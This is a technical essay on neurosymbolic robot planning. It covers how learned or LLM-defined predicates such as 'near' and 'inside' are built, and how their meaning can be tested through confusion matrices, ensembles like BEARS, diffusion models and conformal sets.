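Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, tested Pix2Pred on two other tasks and compared it with their own system, UniPred. In one task, a robot puts toys in a box and wipes the table. In the other, it retrieves objects from among obstacles. Pix2Pred, using GPT-4o, failed to propose some essential predicates, including one for an empty hand, although it had invented that predicate in one of its designers' experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore supplied the right predicates and had GPT-4o judge only whether they held. The table gives the share of unfamiliar scenes for which each version found a correct plan.

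| Version | Table cleaning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pred with the right predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with correct values for `near(robot, box)` | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |

Most of the failures involve the relation "near". In the table-cleaning task, the robot has to push the box away before wiping so that its arm doesn't hit the box, but the box has to be close before the robot can put the towel in it. What counts as "near" therefore depends on the robot's arm. Pix2Pred gave GPT-4o the word and the images but no measurements of the arm. This probably explains part of the problem, though cluttered scenes also made GPT-4o's judgements inconsistent. Some of the remaining errors concerned containment. For example, GPT-4o confused an object already in the box with one that the box was blocking.

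These figures come from the designers of a competing system and cover only five unfamiliar scenes per task, so they are a rough guide. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably be more accurate. But even a model that applied ordinary English words perfectly couldn't determine this particular arm's reach unless the prompt included it.

A vision-language model removes the need to collect labels for every new word and pair of objects, but the meaning of a predicate then depends on the wording of the prompt and the version of the model. A developer who switches to a newer model changes every predicate at once, in every task that uses them.

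### Letting the robot's own actions fix the meaning

UniPred uses a language model too, but only to propose which actions make a predicate true and which make it false. Picking up a toy, for instance, should make `hand_empty` false, and putting it down should make it true again. UniPred tests each proposal by training a classifier on it, as IVNTR does, but it feeds the classifier's error back to the language model, which revises the proposal. The classifier works on features from DINOv3, a pretrained image network. In the experiments with real images, 20 demonstrations per task were enough.

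A predicate for "near" that becomes true when a robot pulls a box towards itself and false when it pushes the box away will track the distances that this robot's actions produce. It might be wrong for a robot with a longer arm.

Wang and colleagues found that the final result depends little on names. When they removed the names of the actions and known predicates from the language model's prompt, success on unfamiliar tasks averaged 91.9% across three simulated domains, compared with 92.3% with the names included, but learning took more than three times as long. The names helped the language model make good guesses, and the demonstrations determined which of those guesses were kept.

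This approach works less well in new surroundings. Wang and colleagues tested two classifiers, `in_box` and `hand_empty`, on 100 photographs each with new objects and backgrounds. The original classifiers performed poorly, especially `hand_empty`. After they expanded the training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images, which required no new labels, accuracy reached 97% for `in_box` and 88% for `hand_empty`.

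On the physical robot, UniPred scored 0.78 out of 1 on table cleaning. Full marks require success on the first attempt. A person choosing the actions, using the same cameras and motor skills, scored 0.87. Most of UniPred's remaining failures came from wrong judgements in situations unlike the training data.

The labels also depend on a fixed list of actions, and each action has to affect a predicate the same way every time. If someone teaches the robot to tip out the box, the developer has to work out what tipping does to `in_box`, and perhaps retrain the classifier. UniPred doesn't rely on a general sense of the word, but it ties the predicate to one robot and its skills.

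### Writing the definition out

Some predicates don't need their own network, because a person or a language model can define them in terms of simpler ones. People can then inspect the definition. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied in *ADVENT* whether a language model can write such definitions and reuse them in later tasks.

They used nine kinds of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew about poker. Each card became a car, with a shape for its suit and a load for its rank. The model saw a few positive and negative examples and wrote definitions in Prolog, a logic programming language. A Prolog program then ran the definitions on the examples and reported where each one held, and the model had up to three rounds to improve them. Finally, a conventional rule learner used the definitions to find a rule for the hand. In the original poker terms,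 one definition looked like this:

```
consecutive_ranks(hand)   if   highest_rank(hand) = lowest_rank(hand) + 4
                               and not duplicate_rank(hand)
```

The model had invented `duplicate_rank` earlier, for hands with one pair. The new definition needs it because the highest rank in 3, 4, 4, 6 and 7 is also four above the lowest.

The rule learner found none of the nine rules when it worked alone and could not treat the cards as having fixed positions. With definitions written in a single attempt, the success rate was 58%. Checking them in Prolog raised it to 80%, compared with 73% when the language model criticised its own work. Without access to definitions from earlier hands, the rate with Prolog checking was 67%. The effect of reuse varied widely between hands:

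| Hand | With earlier definitions | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 63% | 57% | +6 |
| Flush | 91% | 100% | −9 |
| Full house | 89% | 66% | +23 |
| Straight flush | 94% | 63% | +31 |
| Royal flush | 63% | 34% | +29 |

A straight flush combines consecutive ranks with a single suit, so earlier definitions already covered most of it. A flush requires only a single suit, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the earlier definitions were a distraction in learning it.

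The evidence that reuse helped with complex hands is much stronger than the evidence that it hurt with the flush. Each percentage comes from 35 runs, so the difference is 11 runs for the straight flush and three for the flush. The one-pair hand came first in the sequence, when there were no earlier definitions to reuse, so its difference of two runs must be due to chance, and the drop for the flush is only one run larger.

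One of the learned rules also shows that a readable definition can have a misleading name:

```
one_pair(hand)   if   duplicate_rank(hand)
```

A full house also meets this condition. The rule was correct in training because the negative examples came only from lower-ranked hands, and no hand below one pair contains a duplicate rank. Someone who reused `one_pair` to mean "exactly one pair" would get wrong answers. This is the same mistake as learning "not on the table" in place of "inside", but here a reader can find it in one line, without testing any images.

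In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) asked language models to define relations between objects in photographs. One relation was `in_between`, which relates three objects. They wrote their own definition of it using existing relations, used that definition to produce questions with answers, and checked whether a model could write rules that gave the same answers. Before accepting a rule, their system ran it on the current example and on the earlier examples that had led to accepted rules.

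GPT-4o's rules gave the right answer about 97% of the time, and rules from DeepSeek, another large model, did slightly better. GPT-4o's rules made no errors on three other new predicates, such as whether an object is isolated from all others. LLaMA 3, a smaller model, did worst and produced no rules for counting the objects in a class.

The scenes in this experiment were given as correct lists of objects and relations, so the errors were in the definitions, not in perception. But the 97% figure measures agreement with one definition that the researchers chose. In another of their datasets, which contains maps that resemble metro networks, a station is "between" two others if it is on the shortest route connecting them, even if it lies off to one side of both on the map. A robot that uses both kinds of image needs two predicates, and a high score for one predicate is no reason to trust it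 on the other kind of image.

Eiter and colleagues also describe typical mistakes. One rule for checking an object's attributes worked only if the object was burnt. Checking against earlier examples catches such a rule only if it gives the wrong answer on at least one of those examples. The models also wrote rules that had no effect on the answers. For one predicate, the researchers could remove almost nine of GPT-4o's rules on average. These extra rules make a definition harder for a person to check.

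Both studies gave the language model correct facts, which a robot doesn't have. Written definitions make the logic visible, but they don't correct errors in the basic predicates. If a network judges `left_of` from the wrong viewpoint, an `in_between` defined using it will be wrong too.

A robot's ability to plan can depend on whether it judges a condition directly or defines it in terms of other conditions. Before wiping a table, for example, a robot has to know that no toys are on it. Pix2Pred can ask a vision-language model about this in a single question. UniPred instead defines the condition as "for every toy, not on the table" and recalculates it after each planned action. The recalculation is needed because putting a toy away clears the table only if that toy was the last one, so the action has no fixed effect on "table clear". In a simulated version of the task, UniPred solved 93%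 of the unfamiliar problems with the recalculation and none when it treated the condition like an ordinary predicate.

The definition still covers only the toys the object detector has found, whereas a network given a view of the whole table might find one the detector missed.

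## How can one tell whether a reused predicate still means what its name says?

To tell whether a predicate still means what its name says, a developer has to examine the predicate's own output. The system's final answers aren't enough, because wrong concepts can produce right answers, and wrong answers may come from faults in the rules, the object detector or the robot's plan. The system's confidence in its answers is no better a guide. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) trained DeepProbLog to add handwritten digits from 0 to 4, using sums that determine the meaning of 0 but of no other digit. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 2% for the sums and 69% for the digits, and the network got only about 43% of the digits right.

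### A check of `inside` in two kitchens

Suppose a developer trained `inside` in a kitchen where every cup was in the cupboard or on the table, and now wants to use it for the washing machine in a second kitchen. They label one object in each of 240 images from the first kitchen and 60 from the second. These made-up results form a confusion matrix for each kitchen:

| Kitchen and true state | Network outputs "inside" | Network outputs "not inside" |
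|---|---|---|
| First, inside | 118 | 2 |
| First, not inside | 3 | 117 |
| Second, inside | 21 | 9 |
| Second, not inside | 0 | 30 |

The accuracy over all 300 images is 95%, mostly because four-fifths of them come from the old kitchen. In the second kitchen it is 85%, and in all nine errors the network missed a garment in the drum. Such errors make `washer_emptied` true too early. If most of the nine garments are dark, the developer also knows which images to collect for retraining.

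After retraining, the developer needs fresh test images, because the network may now handle the old ones well only because they influenced the training. Suppose it makes no errors on 60 new cases. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of 60 correct outputs in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 5%. Ye and colleagues had five test images for each predicate. Five correct outputs are weak evidence, because a network that is wrong 45% of the time would still produce them about once in twenty attempts.

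Bounding the error rate at 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, and bounding it at 0.5% takes about 600. The error rate on each cup must be roughly 0.5% if a goal with ten cups is to be right 95% of the time.

The cases also have to be independent. Sixty consecutive video frames of one sock are closer to one case than to sixty. The bound applies to the mix of cases in the sample as a whole. If only six of the 60 images show a dark sock in the drum, and the predicate is correct on all six, the upper bound on its error rate for dark socks is still 39%.

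Images from the first kitchen cannot replace these tests, however many there are, because none shows a steel drum behind a glass door. The new images should also include combinations that the first kitchen lacked, such as a cup on the windowsill or a sock in a basket in front of the washer. Only these cases can show whether the predicate means "inside" or "not on the table". A random sample may contain few of them, so the developer should add some deliberately and score them separately from the random sample, which estimates how often errors occur in ordinary use.

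The labels must also follow the new task's convention. If a shirt is still in the drum with a sleeve hanging out, `washer_emptied` should be false. But labellers who learned to call an object "inside" only when the container surrounds all of it would mark the shirt as outside. The network's output could then match every label while the robot leaves the shirt behind.

### Changing one thing at a time

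Pairs of scenes that differ in one respect can show what the output responds to.

| Change to the scene | Correct effect on `inside` | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cup from the cupboard to the windowsill | True becomes false | The network detects "not on the table" |
| Replace a white sock in the drum with a black one | Stays true | It relies on contrast |
| Close the glass door on the sock | Stays true | It relies on the open door |
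| Remove the hand next to the drum | Stays the same | It relies on the hand |

Real photographs rarely change in only one way. Moving a cup also changes its background and shadow, so the developer should repeat each change with several objects and places. A predicate that passes has been tested only on the changes that someone thought to make.

Synthetic scenes give more control. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks with image generators that can produce test sets containing combinations absent from training. Only BDD-OIA, the dashcam task, lacks a generator, but rsbench includes a synthetic counterpart with 3D traffic scenes.

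### Merged concepts and possible shortcuts

rsbench also measures concept collapse, which occurs when a network gives several different concept values the same name. If m values occur in the images and the network ever outputs p of them, then

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

In the driving task, the two concepts have four combinations. A network that outputs "red light" for every stop scene uses only two of the four, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all four, so its collapse is zero, although it is just as unsafe in the ambulance. The measure is also sensitive to stray outputs. If the first network outputs "both" for a single image in a thousand, its collapse falls to 0.25. For a yes-or-no predicate tested alone, such as `inside`, collapse detects only a network that always gives the same output, whereas a confusion matrix shows much more.

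Before any training, the rsbench tool countrss can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows. It writes the conditions on a relabelling as one logical formula and approximately counts the formula's solutions. Marconato and colleagues point out that countrss assumes the network processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. The count can therefore be much too low for a network that processes a whole scene at once.

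A high count of relabellings is a reason to test the concepts, but it doesn't show that this network has learned the wrong ones. For reuse, it helps to check how many of the relabellings would cause an error under the new rule. In the ambulance example, 23 of the driving rule's 27 relabellings would.

Several networks trained separately on the same task can reveal ambiguity without any concept labels. If all of them answer correctly but disagree about a concept, at least one has learned it incorrectly. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiment on whether two digits differ, 11 of 20 networks had swapped zeros and ones. Two networks picked at random from the 20 would disagree about half the time, and five would all agree only about 4% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same easy shortcut.

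### Ensembles trained to disagree

BEARS turns this comparison into a training method. It trains several networks one after another, and each has to get the task's answers right. The training objective also rewards a network for giving concept probabilities that differ from the ensemble's average, and for spreading its probability over several values. BEARS then averages the networks' concept probabilities. If one network labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light" and another labels both "pedestrian", the ensemble gives each label a probability of 50% for either object. Both networks still recognise green lights, so the ensemble stays confident about those.

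The method needs no concept labels. Its theory assumes that each image shows its concepts unambiguously and that the rules give one answer for each combination of concepts. In principle, the ensemble might need as many networks as there are relabellings that fit, but Marconato and colleagues found that five to ten worked well in practice. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks.

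On the digits from 0 to 4, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept calibration error from 69% to 37%, while an ordinary ensemble reduced it only to 64%. BEARS was correctly uncertain about every digit except 0. On BDD-OIA the error fell from 84% to 58%. With errors this large, an output of 0.9 can't be taken as a 90% probability, but the outputs can still show which concepts are most doubtful. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers used them to choose which objects to label. Concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 labels, whereas it levelled off at around 75% when they chose objects at random or by the uncertainty of a single DeepProbLog network.

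The researchers also tested BEARS on sums absent from training, where it reduced the concept calibration error from 87% to 38%. These sums were new combinations of familiar digits, so the result is weak evidence about how BEARS would perform in a new kitchen. If every image in the first kitchen shows a pale object, all the networks may miss a black sock with equal confidence. The developer also has to train the ensemble on the original task, which may be impossible for someone who has received only a finished `inside` network.

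### Joint distributions over concepts

A single network can express the same ambiguity if it gives probabilities to whole combinations of concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that a network with independent outputs can represent every possible weighting of the confusable combinations only if there are at most two of them and they differ in a single concept. The driving rule allows three combinations for "stop", which is too many. With pedestrian labels, the only uncertainty is whether a scene with a pedestrian also has a red light, and independent outputs can express that.

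*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and the concepts already revealed. Suppose the answer is that two binary digits differ. The first digit might come out as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second then takes the other value. The system can therefore produce (0, 1) and (1, 0) half the time each without ever producing (0, 0). To answer a question, it draws many combinations of concept values, applies the rules to each and takes the most common answer.

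Training uses only the task's answers, with an extra term that encourages the system to cover all the combinations that fit. The table gives the concept calibration errors from the researchers' comparison:

| System | Digits 0 to 4, training sums | Digits 0 to 4, other sums | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69.4% | 86.7% | 38.9% |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 36.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Diffusion model | 4.6% | 11.2% | 18.9% |

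The diffusion model's digit results come from a version whose extra term considers only combinations that give the right answer. Its BDD-OIA result comes from a simpler version, which had an error of 37.9% on the training sums, about the same as BEARS. The BDD-OIA errors for DeepProbLog and BEARS are much lower here than in the BEARS paper, so it is safer to compare systems within one study than across the two.

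Good calibration doesn't make the concepts correct. On the addition task that never mixes even and odd digits, the better version of the diffusion model had a calibration error of 2.6% but got 20% of the digits right. On sums outside the training set, almost none of its answers were correct. A developer would know from the model's low confidence not to reuse its digit predicate, but would still need another one.

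Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf get a similar warning from a single trained network by averaging its output over the relabellings that the rules allow. They tested this on digits from 0 to 5, with training labels that identified 0 but didn't distinguish 1 from 2, or 3, 4 and 5 from one another. Averaging reduced the calibration error on the confusable digits from 0.588 to 0.013, compared with 0.102 for BEARS and 0.021 for a diffusion model with ten times as much training. But averaging makes 3, 4 and 5 equally likely even if the network happened to learn them correctly, so the result shows what the training task left undecided rather than what the network learned.

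### Sets of candidates with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate values instead of one. For `inside`, the set might contain "inside", "not inside" or both. The developer first runs the network on labelled cases and records the probability it assigns to each case's true value. For 90% coverage, they choose a threshold that about 90% of those probabilities meet, with a small correction for sample size. The set for a new image contains every value whose probability meets the threshold. It includes the true value at least 90% of the time, however poor the network is, provided the labelled cases and the new images are exchangeable. Roughly, this means they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order.

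In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) add the task's rules. Their method, COCOCO, builds a set of concept combinations and a set of answers, then removes every combination whose answer is not in the answer set and every answer that no remaining combination supports. If each set starts with 90% coverage and the rules are correct, both still have at least 80% coverage afterwards.

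On a chest X-ray task, COCOCO reduced the average concept set from 5.3 combinations to 2.9, while measured coverage fell from 91% to 83%. When the task was to add only even or only odd digits, and training used no concept labels, the original sets contained all 100 pairs of digits. COCOCO cut them to about 12 pairs, with 90% coverage. Sets that large are a sign that the network can't identify the digits. But the rules can't remove a reasoning shortcut's combination from the set, because it leads to the right answer. The concept labels in the calibration data keep the true combination in the set as well.

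The guarantee doesn't hold when the context changes. Suppose the original `inside` network always gives 0.98 to the value it predicts and 0.02 to the other. It made five errors on the 240 images from the first kitchen, so a threshold set on those images admits only the predicted value. In the second kitchen, that value was right in 51 of 60 images, or 85%, which is below the required 90%. For garments in the drum, it was right in only 70%.

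Setting the threshold on the 60 labelled images from the second kitchen restores the guarantee for new images from that kitchen. But the network was wrong on 15% of those 60 images, so the threshold has to admit values to which the network assigns a probability as low as 0.02, and every set now contains both "inside" and "not inside". The robot can't act on such a set, but the developer learns that the predicate isn't ready for this kitchen. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so it may not hold for dark socks.

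Bortolotti and colleagues took their calibration and test cases from the same part of each dataset, so their experiments don't test a change of context. A rule that uses many atoms also needs more labels. To cover ten concepts together with 90% probability, the standard method allows each only a 1% chance of being left out, which makes the sets larger. A variant of COCOCO avoids dividing the 10% chance of error among the concepts.

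### Which faults each check can find

| Check | Meaning wrong from the start | Meaning altered by later training | Meaning that doesn't fit the new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Only if it causes wrong answers | Only if it causes wrong answers | Only if the new task has labelled answers that expose it |
| Concept labels in each context | Yes, if the cases separate the possible meanings | Yes, if repeated after training | Yes, if the labels follow the new convention |
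| Collapse | Merged values only | Merged values only | No |
| Shortcut count | Shows that it could happen | Shows whether the new training task allows it | No |
| Scenes that differ in one respect | Yes, for the changes tested | Yes, if repeated after training | Yes, if the expected results follow the new convention |
| BEARS and joint distributions | Show ambiguity in the training task | Not by themselves | No |
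| Conformal sets | Larger sets if errors are common enough | The same, after recalibration | The same, with labels from the new context |

Drift is the easiest of these faults to notice if the developer has kept the old network. They can run both versions on stored images from the first kitchen and look at the cases where the outputs differ. They need labels only to decide which version is right. The comparison can miss changes that affect only new kinds of image, such as one of a green object that the updated network now classifies as gray.

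A poor fit with the new context is harder to find, because the network may be classifying exactly as it was trained to. The members of an ensemble trained on a survey of completed crossings could agree perfectly about `walk_cross` and still detect crossings too late for driver assistance. The developer can find this problem only by asking someone who knows the new task to label cases where the two uses differ, such as a person who has just stepped off the kerb.
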